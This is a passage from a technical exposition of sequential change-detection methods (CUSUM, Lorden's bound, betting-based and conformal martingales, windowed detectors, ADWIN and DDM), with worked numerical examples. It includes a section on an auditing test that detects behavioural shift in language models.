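with an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. In the trace below, the distribution changes after the fourth observation. The threshold is 1, which is far too low for real use but keeps the example short.

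| Observation | Value | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.325 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.625 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.075 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −0.225 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.200 |

The alarm comes at the eighth observation, the fourth after the change, when W is the sum of the last four log-likelihood ratios. In general, W equals the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over any stretch of data ending at the present. The CUSUM therefore in effect tries every possible change point and keeps the one with the most evidence, while the owner has to store only one number.

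An older method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, tests each observation separately. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that it remains popular because it is simple but can be slow to detect small changes. In the standard example, a one-sided chart needs an alarm threshold of 3.72 to average 10,000 observations between false alarms. After the shift, it takes around 1,550 observations on average for a value to exceed that threshold.

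### Lorden's bound

A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but also the average run length. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out the best possible trade-off. He measured the delay in the worst case, over every possible change point and every possible set of observations before it. Among all detectors with an average run length of at least γ, the smallest achievable delay is approximately

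$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)},$$

and the ratio between the two approaches 1 as γ grows. For an average run length of 10,000 in the standard example, this gives 9.21/0.125, or about 74 observations.

Lorden showed that the CUSUM achieves this by comparing it with a series of one-sided tests. A new Wald test starts at every observation, with an upper boundary at ln γ and no lower one. The CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ raises its alarm when the first of these tests does. When nothing has changed, each test has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever raising an alarm, and Lorden proved that the first alarm from any of them then comes after at least γ observations on average. If the distribution changes, one of the tests starts at the change, and its total climbs by KL(Q||P) per observation on average until it reaches ln γ. The harder part of the proof shows that no other detector does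 better. Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by showing that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every average run length, as long as the threshold gives exactly that run length.

The figure of 74 is only a leading term, and it is too high in this example. With a threshold of 9.21, a standard approximation that allows for overshoot gives an average run length of about 143,000, far above the 10,000 that the owner wanted. A threshold of about 6.55 is enough for 10,000, which gives a delay of about 49 observations. The bound is more accurate for differences in delay. It implies that a tenfold increase in the average run length adds ln 10/0.125, or about 18 observations, to the delay, and the finer approximation agrees.

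Lorden's worst case assumes the least helpful possible data before the change, but this pessimism makes little difference when false alarms are rare. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* instead averages over the data before the change, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same leading term for both measures. For the CUSUM, the two measures are equal, because its average delay is longest when W is zero at the time of the change, and W is always zero at the start of the stream.

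### The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic

The CUSUM keeps only the most convincing change point. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them, using the rule

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\frac{q(x_t)}{p(x_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

On the eight observations above, R stands at 2.6 just before the change and at 17.8 after the eighth.

Its threshold is easier to justify. Under P the likelihood ratio averages 1, so R rises by an average of 1 per observation when nothing changes. The average of R at a false alarm therefore equals the average number of observations until that alarm. Since R must have reached the threshold B, the average run length is at least B. This bound is also tighter than the CUSUM's. In the standard example, a B of 10,000 gives an average run length of about 13,000.

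Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a 2009 comparison in which CUSUM had the shorter delay for early changes and Shiryaev-Roberts for late ones. An owner who expects the scanner to work normally for years therefore has some reason to prefer Shiryaev-Roberts, although their delays have the same leading term.

### What the average run length leaves open

A detector with an average run length of 10,000 can raise a false alarm well before the 10,000th observation. For a CUSUM with this average, false alarms arrive at nearly random times, so the chance of one in the first 1,000 observations is close to 10%. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a detector can often raise a false alarm early and still have a long average run length. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at the first observation half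 of the time, and after 20,000 observations otherwise, has an average run length of about 10,000.

A finite average run length also means that a false alarm is certain eventually. An owner who cannot accept this can limit the probability of ever raising one to, say, 5%, but detection is then slower. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that the delay must then grow with the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the owner knows both distributions. In the standard example, to a first approximation, making that time 100 times as long adds ln 100/0.125, or about 37 observations, to the delay.

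### When P or Q is wrong

Every calculation in this section assumes that the owner knows both densities. Small errors in P can make false alarms much more frequent, because they accumulate over the long period before any shift. A training sample of 400 observations estimates the mean of P with a standard error of 0.05. If the unshifted data average 0.05 more than the owner believes, the CUSUM with a nominal average run length of 10,000 raises a false alarm about every 3,700 observations, or about every 1,500 if they average 0.1 more.

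Q is harder to know, since the owner usually has to specify it before seeing any data from it. Suppose the new data come from a third distribution, R. The log-likelihood ratio then changes the total by an average of

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P) - \mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,Q)$$

per observation. The total drifts upwards only if R is closer to the guess Q than to P. With Q at a mean of 0.5, this requires a true mean above 0.25. The table shows how the CUSUM with a threshold of 6.55 performs when the variance stays at 1 and the mean moves to different places. The last column gives the delay of a CUSUM designed for the true mean, with the same average run length.

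| True mean | Drift per observation | Average wait for an alarm | With the right Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.375 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | +0.125 | 49 | 49 |
| 0.2 | −0.025 | about 350 | about 220 |
| 0 (no shift) | −0.125 | 10,000 | – |
| −0.5 | −0.375 | over a billion | 49 |

Underestimating the size of a shift does little harm. If the shift is smaller than expected, with a true mean of 0.2, the total drifts slightly downward, but random variation still carries it to the threshold within a few hundred observations. A mean of −0.5 is as far from P as the expected mean of +0.5, and a CUSUM designed for it would need only 49 observations. But the CUSUM designed for +0.5 falls three times as fast as it did before the change and stays near zero, so the owner gets even fewer alarms than when nothing was wrong.

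With boundaries set for 5% error rates and a true mean of −0.5, Wald's test almost always concludes wrongly that there is no shift, after about eight observations on average. The 1948 theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply here because the data come from neither of the two distributions it covers.

If the mean could shift in either direction, the owner can run two CUSUMs, one for +0.5 and one for −0.5. Each needs an average run length of 20,000 to keep the pair's at 10,000, which lengthens the delay from 49 to about 55 observations. If the size of the shift is also unknown, Veeravalli and Banerjee describe two ways to cover a family of possible Qs. The owner can use the member that best fits the recent data, or average the likelihood ratios over all members. Both methods match Lorden's leading term for nearly every member of the family, but neither has a simple recursion like Page's, so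 the owner must store and reprocess past observations. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) designs a single CUSUM for the pair of distributions in the family that is hardest to tell apart, which keeps the recursion but lengthens the delay for the others.

All of these methods require a family of distributions that includes the one after the change. If a new scanner halves the spread of the brightness values but leaves their mean at 0, the pair of CUSUMs for shifted means would raise an alarm less than once in a trillion observations.

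## Sequential tests when the distributions are unknown

The owner had to specify Q in advance and guessed wrong, so the pair of CUSUMs misses a scanner that halves the spread of the brightness values. An owner who knows neither P nor Q can still monitor a stream by treating the test as a series of bets against "no shift". The owner can learn what the shift looks like as data arrive and adjust the bets to match.

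### Testing by betting

An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before seeing each observation x, the bettor chooses a nonnegative function b such that b(x) averages at most 1 if x comes from P. When x arrives, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by b(x). The owner announces a shift when the wealth reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 for an alpha of 0.05.

Suppose for now that the owner knows P. Let u be the share of P that lies at or below x. Without a shift, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5 and the bet

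$$b(x) = 1 + \eta\,(u - 0.5)$$

is fair for any stake η between −2 and 2. A positive stake wins when x is high and a negative one wins when x is low. The table traces five bets with a stake of 1. The first four values are the shifted observations from the CUSUM example.

| Bet | Value x | Share u | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.885 | 1.385 | 1.38 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.421 | 0.921 | 1.28 |
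| 3 | 1.5 | 0.933 | 1.433 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.816 | 1.316 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.618 | 1.118 | 2.69 |

The wealth is still far below 20, so the owner continues. Looking after every bet does no harm, because of an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If nothing has changed,

$$\Pr(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor stops betting once the wealth reaches 1/alpha. Without a shift, no bet raises the average wealth, so at any time the average over all possible unshifted streams is at most 1. If a share s of those streams have raised an alarm by then, they contribute at least s/alpha to that average, so s cannot exceed alpha. This holds at every time, so the chance of a false alarm stays at or below alpha even if the monitor runs forever. By contrast, the repeated 5% test in the previous section was certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

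The choice of bet affects only the power. Multiplying a fair bet b(x) by the density p(x) gives another density r(x), provided b averages exactly 1 under P, so every such bet amounts to a guess that the shifted data come from r. After the shift, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,r)$$

per observation. The best possible bet is therefore the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), which gains 0.125 nats per observation in the standard example. The bet in the table gains 0.095 with a stake of 1 and about 0.11 with a stake of 1.5. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so the stake of 1 needs roughly 31 observations and the likelihood ratio 24.

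### Betting on ranks

When P is unknown, the owner cannot compute u, but can rank each new observation among the earlier ones. High-dimensional observations must first be reduced to a single score, such as the entropy of a classifier's outputs, which is high when the classifier is unsure. The owner starts with a reference sample of n scores. If the t-th new score is the r-th smallest of the n + t scores so far, the owner draws a random number between (r − 1)/(n + t) and r/(n + t). This number, called a conformal p-value, replaces u.

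With the three training values from the permutation example, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, a new value of 0.6 ranks fourth out of four, so its p-value lies somewhere between 0.75 and 1. If nothing has changed, every ordering of the scores is equally likely. The newest score then has the same chance of each rank whatever the order of the earlier ones, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bets on them are fair for any P, and Ville's inequality applies. The resulting wealth process is a conformal test martingale. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value.)

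The method weakens after the shift because shifted observations join the comparison set and make later ones look ordinary. In the standard example, a test observation exceeds a training observation 63.8% of the time, so with a large reference sample the first shifted observation has an average p-value of about 0.638. If the shift is present from the start and the reference sample contains 100 observations, the average p-value of the next observation falls to 0.569 after 100 shifted observations have joined the set, and to 0.514 after 900.

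The total evidence is therefore limited even if the stream never ends. For small departures, the best stake gains about six times the squared distance of the average p-value from 0.5. Over an endless shifted stream, these gains add up to roughly 0.11 nats per reference observation. With 20 reference observations, the total is about 2.2 nats. An alarm needs 3.0, so a typical run would never detect the shift.

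Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this problem test-time contamination. In their plot, the running average of the p-values rises after a change at observation 300, then drifts back towards 0.5. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 conformal martingales on streams with a harmful label shift. When the shift was present from the first observation, the martingales had no earlier data to compare it with and did not grow. When it began a little later, only a small fraction detected it, although it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

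### Paying for uncertainty about P

One repair is to rank every new score only among a fixed set of n reference scores, but doing this naively breaks the false-alarm guarantee. If the reference scores happen to be slightly low, unshifted observations will rank slightly too high for as long as the monitor runs, and a bettor who notices can profit. The average gain is about 1/(2n) nats per observation, so with 100 reference scores the wealth would reach 20 after about 600 observations, even without a shift.

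Shaer and colleagues charge the bettor for this uncertainty. Let û be the share of reference scores at or below x. A standard inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference sample, that û differs from the true share u by at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every x at once. The conditional martingale uses the bet

$$b(x) = 1 + \eta\,(\hat u - 0.5) - |\eta|\,\varepsilon.$$

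The last term deducts an amount that grows with the stake, so a bettor can profit in the long run only if the average of û differs from 0.5 by more than ε. When the inequality holds, errors in the reference sample alone cannot produce a difference that large. In return, the evidence no longer fades, because shifted data never join the comparison set. Shaer and colleagues give conditions under which the test is certain to detect a shift eventually, and a bound on the expected delay.

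The penalty is large when the reference sample is small. With δ at 0.1, ε is 0.039 for 1,000 reference scores and 0.122 for 100. With fewer than about 80, ε exceeds 0.138, the full distance from 0.5 in the standard example. Shaer and colleagues report an advantage over the standard martingale when the reference sample is of reasonable size, such as more than 500.

The guarantee also assumes that the inequality holds for the owner's particular reference sample, so with alpha at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, the overall false-alarm rate is only certain to stay below 14.5%. In simulations with unshifted normal data it stayed below 5%, but tied values can break the guarantee. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, ran the released code on fair coin flips, with 1,000 in the reference sample and 200 in the stream. The code raised a false alarm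 in all 5,000 runs. About half of the reference flips are 0, so û is about 0.5 for a new 0 and exactly 1 for a new 1, and it averages about 0.75 even without a shift. Breaking ties at random avoids this problem.

### The exact odds for a reused reference sample

Kuang and Xia also keep the reference sample fixed, but instead of taxing the stake they work out the correct odds. The n reference scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the t-th new score falls into a particular gap, given where the earlier ones fell, is exactly

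$$\frac{1 + \text{number of earlier new scores in that gap}}{n + t}.$$

A gap that already contains many scores is probably wide, so the next score is more likely to fall in it. The formula is the same for every continuous P, and random tie-breaking extends it to other distributions.

In the permutation example, the training values −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 leave four gaps, and the test values 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 all fall into the top one. The formula gives probabilities of 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, which multiply to 1/20, the p-value of the permutation test. A bettor who ignored the dependence and used 1/4 each time would get 1/64 and overstate the evidence.

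Putting the whole wealth on the top gap each time would have turned 1 into 20, but a single score elsewhere would have wiped it out. Kuang and Xia's predictive rank martingale bets more cautiously:

1. Give the new score a position between 0 and 1, equal to the share of reference scores below it.
2. Convert the position into points with a function chosen in advance. The order version uses the position itself.
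3. Subtract the average number of points that the exact odds predict. Call the result Z.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λZ, where λ is the stake.
5. Adjust λ in the direction that would have paid more, and move on to the next score.

In the example, Z is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33. The stake starts at 0 and rises to its maximum of 1 after the first score, so the wealth goes from 1 to 1.4 and then to 1.87.

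Z falls even though every score is as high as possible, because the odds adapt to the shifted data. If the shift is present from the start, the expected value of Z shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), about as fast as the signal of the standard martingale. Correct odds therefore don't prevent dilution. Kuang and Xia prove that a small reference sample limits the power of every test whose guarantee holds for all P.

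Even so, their method did well on CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur. They trained no new model and used the entropy of a public classifier's outputs as the score. The reference images were clean, every image in the stream had the strongest level of corruption, and they ran 150 trials for each reference size. The table shows how many images the method needed to detect the shift in 80% of trials.

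| Method | 20 reference images | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive rank martingale, order version | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Predictive rank martingale, combined version | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Standard conformal martingale | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Conditional martingale | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The conditional martingale is weakened by its tax, which is 0.30 with 20 reference images, so a score's position has to average above 0.80 or below 0.20 before the bets are profitable. Some of the gap between the rank martingale and the standard martingale may come from larger bets, because the rank martingale could stake up to 1 and the standard martingale only up to 0.5.

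With 1,000 reference observations, the methods differ less. After an immediate shift in a normal mean from 0 to 1, the order version needed 24 observations to reach 80% detection, the conditional martingale 30 and the standard martingale 37. The exact odds therefore help an owner with a large archive much less than one with 20 images.

### Shifts that cancel in the ranks

Like the Mann-Whitney test, the order version can miss a change of spread around a fixed centre, because extra high scores and extra low scores cancel out. Kuang and Xia tested three such shifts from a standard normal distribution. One raised the standard deviation to 1.5, and the other two gave the distribution heavier tails but kept its variance. With 1,000 reference observations and 1,000 shifted ones, the order version, the conditional martingale and the standard martingale almost never detected these shifts.

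A different way of awarding points fixes this. The dispersion version scores each position by its distance from the middle, |2u − 1|, which averages 0.5 without a shift. For a normal distribution whose standard deviation changes from 1 to σ, the average moves by

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sigma - \frac{1}{2}.$$

For the scanner that halves the spread, the change is −0.20, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.138 that the order version gets from the standard example. The dispersion version detected nearly all the symmetric shifts in the simulations.

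An owner who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can give half of the initial wealth to each version and add up their wealth. The total is at least half of what either version would have had with the full amount, so its logarithm is lower than the better version's by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This combined version, shown in the table, also detected nearly all the symmetric shifts. Some changes could still cancel out under both ways of awarding points.

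### The cost of a long quiet period

A bettor's wealth, like the running total in Wald's test, falls until a shift occurs. In the standard example, a bettor with a stake of 1 and a known P would need about 1,900 shifted observations to recover the losses from 4,000 unshifted ones.

Martingales that learn their stakes lose less before a shift because the stake shrinks towards zero, but the stake then takes time to grow again after the shift. Liu and colleagues measured this effect for the conditional martingale with 1,000 reference observations and a shift in the mean from 0 to 1. The median delay was 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 unshifted observations. Shaer and colleagues had tried to limit the losses by setting small stakes to zero and placing no bets during a warm-up period. Good settings for both depend on how long it takes for the shift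 to come, which is not known in advance.

Liu and colleagues instead divide the initial wealth among a series of bettors, one for each possible start of the shift. Each holds its share in cash until its turn comes, so the bettor who starts just after the change has lost nothing by then. Once a bettor starts, it splits its money among cash, a bet on higher scores and a bet on lower ones. It chooses the split with a universal portfolio, a method from investment theory that averages over all fixed splits, giving more weight to those that have earned more so far. The owner doesn't have to set stakes or a warm-up.

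The shares must add up to 1, so later bettors get very little. The bettor who starts at observation s receives

$$\ln 2\left(\frac{1}{\ln(s+1)} - \frac{1}{\ln(s+2)}\right),$$

which is 37% for the first and about 2.5 millionths for the one who starts after 4,000 observations. To make up for such a small share, the later bettor needs an extra 12.9 nats, or about 117 more observations in the standard example at 0.11 nats each. If the quiet period is ten times as long, the extra rises only to 15.7 nats. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the quiet period.

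In the simulations, multiplying the quiet period by e, about 2.7, added only 2.2 to 3.8 observations to the median delay. With a shift from 0 to 1 after 4,000 unshifted observations, the method detected 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, while the conditional martingale needed 245. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, with 1,000 reference images and a shift after 8,000 clean images, the median delay was 51 for the new method and 245 for the conditional martingale. On the simulated data, the two methods performed similarly when the shift came immediately, so the new method's advantage is mainly on late shifts. The method still uses the taxed bet, so it cannot be expected to find a shift smaller than the tax.

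As the previous section noted, no method can remove the logarithmic growth if the total chance of a false alarm must stay below alpha forever. More precisely, Liu and colleagues prove that for every large time t, some change point between t and 2t costs an expected delay of at least the order of

$$\frac{\ln(t/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

This is because the owner must limit the total chance of a false alarm over an unlimited time. Dividing a limit of 5% among thousands of possible change points leaves a tiny share for most of them, and the detector needs more evidence to raise an alarm when the share is smaller.

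### Controlling only the average run length

An owner who can tolerate an occasional false alarm can avoid this drawback by giving every new bettor a full unit of wealth instead of a share. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic from the previous section does this when P and Q are known. E-detectors, a framework by Shin and colleagues, extend it to unknown distributions. If the alarm sounds when the total wealth reaches γ, the average run length is at least γ, for the same reason as with Shiryaev-Roberts.

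The wealth of the bettor who starts just after the change now has to grow from 1 to γ, no matter when the change comes. For an average run length of 10,000, that takes 9.2 nats. With permanent control at an alpha of 0.05 and a change after 4,000 observations, the restarting portfolio needs 12.9 + 3.0 = 15.9 nats, plus a smaller amount for learning the stakes.

Vladimir Vovk proposed a version of CUSUM for conformal martingales. It divides the current wealth by its lowest earlier value and raises the alarm when the ratio reaches γ. Its average run length is at least γ for any P, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that it can be slow. In one of their examples, the bettor divides the wealth between a bold bet on higher ranks and a more cautious bet on lower ranks. Both lose money before the change, but the bold bet loses it faster, so most of the remaining wealth is on lower ranks when the ranks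 rise. If the change comes after about √γ observations, the delay is also at least of order √γ. The standard martingale with permanent control is also slow in another of their examples, where even with the right bet the delay is at least about 9% of the number of observations before the change.

Their remedy is again to start a new bettor at every observation. Giving the bettors shares of starting money that add up to at most 1 provides permanent control of false alarms, and giving each a full unit controls the average run length. With full units, the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is also at most m/γ. This bound excludes detectors that often raise an alarm at once but have a long average run length. In a simulation of permanent control, where the mean shifted from 0 to 1.2, the standard martingale's median delay at the latest change points was about 350 times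 that of the restarted one.

The main theorem concerns the best achievable delay. For any P and Q with a finite, positive divergence, the method's delay is asymptotically

$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)},$$

where T is the length of the quiet period. The first applies to permanent control and the second to control of the average run length. The second is Lorden's bound for known distributions, so not knowing P or Q adds nothing to the leading term. The change must come late enough for the stream to reveal P first.

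To do this, the method learns which scores have become more common. It divides the stream into short blocks, makes a histogram of the ranks in each block, and reorders the ranks in the next block so that those most frequent in the previous one come at the top. It then only has to bet that the reordered ranks will be high. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the reordering depends only on earlier ranks.

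The theorem has little relevance to streams of realistic length. By the paper's formula, the histogram keeps a single bin until the stream is about 10¹¹¹ observations long or, with control of the average run length, until γ is that large. With one bin there is nothing to reorder, so in practice the method bets only that the original scores will rise. The simulation used a fixed score and did not test the learning step. For now, the practical gain comes from restarting the bets, and the owner still has to choose a score that the shift will change.

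All of these monitors are designed to raise an alarm at any lasting change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights the conformal ranks so that the monitor can adapt to mild covariate shifts, which matters for streams that keep changing.

### Auditing a language model's behaviour

A company that fine-tunes a language model for one task may change its behaviour elsewhere. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to compare a current model with an earlier, approved version. The auditor chooses a behaviour that a program can score from 0 to 1, such as how toxic an answer is, and repeats these steps:

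1. Send the same new prompts to both models and score their answers.
2. Pass each score through a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches to tell the two models apart.
3. Multiply the wealth, for each prompt, by 1 + φ(approved model's score) − φ(current model's score).
4. Announce a change if the wealth reaches 1/alpha. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the data so far and continue.

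If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the two φ terms have the same average, so the bet is fair. The network's outputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps the wealth from becoming negative.

An auditor may want to ignore small changes, so Richter and colleagues allow a tolerance ε, the most that any allowed network's average output may differ between the two models. Within this tolerance, the factor in step 3 averages at most 1 + ε. Dividing the factor by e^ε, which is slightly larger than 1 + ε, makes the bet fair again.

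They tried the test without tolerance on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. For each model, they produced ten altered versions by fine-tuning away its safety training, then scored the toxicity of answers to prompts from a public collection. They ran the test 48 times per altered version, with an alpha of 0.05 and up to 2,000 prompts per run in batches of 100. On Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for those further away. Many detections took only hundreds of prompts.

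To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models, which means at most one false alarm in the 24 repetitions for each model. That is too few repetitions to measure the rate precisely, but Ville's inequality already limits it.

This auditor can obtain a fresh observation from P for each one from Q, because the approved model can answer every new prompt. The test therefore avoids both dilution and the penalty for a small reference sample. A hospital that has removed its old scanner cannot take more images with it, and the auditor would be in the same position if the provider withdrew the approved version. The test covers only the behaviour that the auditor chose to score, so a model could become worse at arithmetic without affecting a test of toxicity.

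## Streams whose distribution keeps moving

The sequential tests in the last two sections assume that a stream follows P, changes once and then follows Q. Many streams keep changing instead. Liu and colleagues give two examples: a camera lens gradually degrades, and the questions people ask a language model evolve. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, adds changes in fashion and season. Such streams cause three problems for a test built for one abrupt change.

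- Gradual drift has no clear change point, because the difference from P is almost zero when it begins. Suppose the mean in the standard example rises from 0 by 0.001 per observation. A CUSUM designed for a mean of 0.5 starts to trend upwards only when the mean passes 0.25, after 250 observations. If the owner then takes a new reference sample, the drift soon sets off another alarm.
- With seasonal recurrence, a reference sample from the summer causes an alarm every winter. If the owner replaces it with winter data, the alarm returns in the summer.
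- Dependence means that neighbouring observations resemble each other. A run of high values is then weaker evidence of a shift than a test for independent data assumes.

### Comparing two windows

A common approach is to compare recent observations with earlier ones from the same stream. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, do this as follows:

1. Store the first observations in a reference window.
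2. Keep the latest observations in a current window, which moves forward by one with each new arrival.
3. After each move, compute a distance between the two windows, and announce a change if it exceeds a threshold.
4. After an alarm, empty both windows and start again.

Some detectors compare a reference window of earlier data with a window of recent data. They run several pairs of windows at once, because short windows suit sudden, large changes and long ones suit small, lasting changes. The reference window stays fixed between alarms. If it moved too, a slow drift would affect both windows, and the difference between them could stay too small to detect.

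The distance can be any two-sample statistic. Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*, use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which works for categories as well as for data in several dimensions. Kifer and colleagues instead let the owner choose a collection 𝒜 of sets that matter, such as all ranges of brightness, and look for the set whose probability has changed the most:

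$$d_{\mathcal{A}}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{A\in\mathcal{A}} |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

If 𝒜 contains every possible set, the distance is twice the total variation. Kifer and colleagues reject this choice as too sensitive, because two distributions can be far apart in total variation even if they differ only in the ninth decimal place. If 𝒜 contains only sets of the form "everything below x", the distance is twice the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap.

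Comparing the share of values within an interval makes some changes easier to detect. When a scanner halves the standard deviation of a standard normal distribution, the largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is 0.16, but the share of values between −0.68 and 0.68 rises from 50% to 83%, a gap of 0.32. The interval also shows the owner where the new images are concentrated.

To set the threshold, Kifer and colleagues use the fact that, for independent continuous data, the largest distance in an unshifted stream has the same distribution whatever P is. The owner can therefore simulate that distribution once and choose a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm within, say, 20,000 observations to 5%. Kifer and colleagues did this for each of four pairs of windows, with 200 to 1,600 observations per window. On unchanged streams of two million observations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance produced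 an average of 8 false alarms and the interval distance 9.8. When the 5% limit applied to 50,000 observations instead, the averages fell to 0.6 and 1.8.

### How long a window should be

Suppose that the mean of a stream with variance 1 rises by s per observation, and that the owner compares two adjacent windows of w observations each, both moving. Once the drift fills both windows, their means differ by sw on average, and the standard error of the difference is √(2/w). The difference reaches three standard errors when

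$$w = \left(\frac{18}{s^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For a rise of 0.001 per observation, this gives a length of about 262. The table shows how other lengths perform on the same drift, ignoring random variation in the averages.

| Observations per window | Largest difference, in standard errors | Observations from the start of the drift until the difference reaches three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | never |
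| 100 | 0.7 | never |
| 262 | 3.0 | 524 |
| 350 | 4.6 | 406 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 518 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 775 |

Short windows miss the drift completely. Very long windows detect it late because they average the drifted observations with many older ones. Even with the best length, around 350, the mean has risen by 0.41 before the alarm, which is most of the shift in the standard example.

The best window length also depends on the kind of change. If the mean jumps by 0.5, the difference between window means reaches three standard errors after 72 observations with windows of 72, but takes 600 observations with windows of 5,000. A fixed reference window helps with slow drift. If it dates from before the drift, the difference keeps growing and reaches three standard errors after 625 observations, even with windows of 50.

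A distance that is sensitive to every kind of change needs more data to detect this drift than a comparison of averages does. Between adjacent windows of 262 observations, the drift produces a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.034 nats. With ten bins, the estimated divergence averages about 0.034 nats even when nothing has changed. A test on the binned estimate with an alpha of 0.05 detects the drift about half of the time, compared with 85% for a two-sided comparison of averages.

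### ADWIN and DDM

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, lets the data determine the length. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007 for values between 0 and 1, such as a record of a model's errors (1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer). It keeps one window and repeats these steps:

1. Add the new observation to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and compare the averages of the two parts.
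3. If any difference exceeds its threshold, drop the oldest observations and return to step 2.
4. Announce a change if the window has shrunk.

For an older part of length a and a newer part of length b, the threshold is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{h}\ln\frac{2w}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3h}\ln\frac{2w}{\delta}, \qquad \frac{1}{h}=\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b},$$

where w is the length of the whole window, σ² is the variance of the values in it, and δ sets how cautious the detector is. While nothing changes, the window grows and the estimates become more precise. During a steady drift, it settles at a length that grows as the drift slows, much like the formula for w above. To save memory, ADWIN stores summaries of blocks and checks only the splits between them.

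The drift detection method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, also monitors a model's errors. After i predictions, it computes the error rate p_i so far and its standard deviation

$$s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i},$$

and it remembers the values from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i exceeds the lowest error rate by two of the remembered standard deviations, and announces drift at three. The owner can then retrain the model on the observations since the warning.

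A long period without change affects the two methods differently. Suppose a model's error rate then jumps from 10% to 20%. The table shows roughly when each detector signals the change, assuming that errors occur at the expected rate and that ADWIN uses a δ of 0.05.

| Predictions before the change | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 670 |
| 10,000 | 640 | 410 |

DDM takes longer to detect a change as its history grows because its error rate averages over everything since the last alarm, whereas ADWIN gets faster because it compares the newest errors with an older average that has become more precise. DDM is faster after 1,000 predictions partly because its threshold is looser. It has no setting that fixes a false-alarm rate. ADWIN's δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, but this is a weak guarantee over a stream of millions of observations.

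To monitor errors, both methods need the correct labels soon after the predictions, and a breast-screening service doesn't have them that soon. ADWIN can also monitor a number that doesn't require labels, such as the model's confidence, but it compares averages, so it misses a change that affects only the spread.

### Dependence between observations

If neighbouring observations have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation falls to ρ² at a distance of two, ρ³ at three and so on, the variance of a long average is larger than for independent data by a factor of

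$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

A test that doesn't account for this underestimates how much averages vary by chance. The table shows the effect on a two-sided comparison of averages with a nominal alpha of 0.05.

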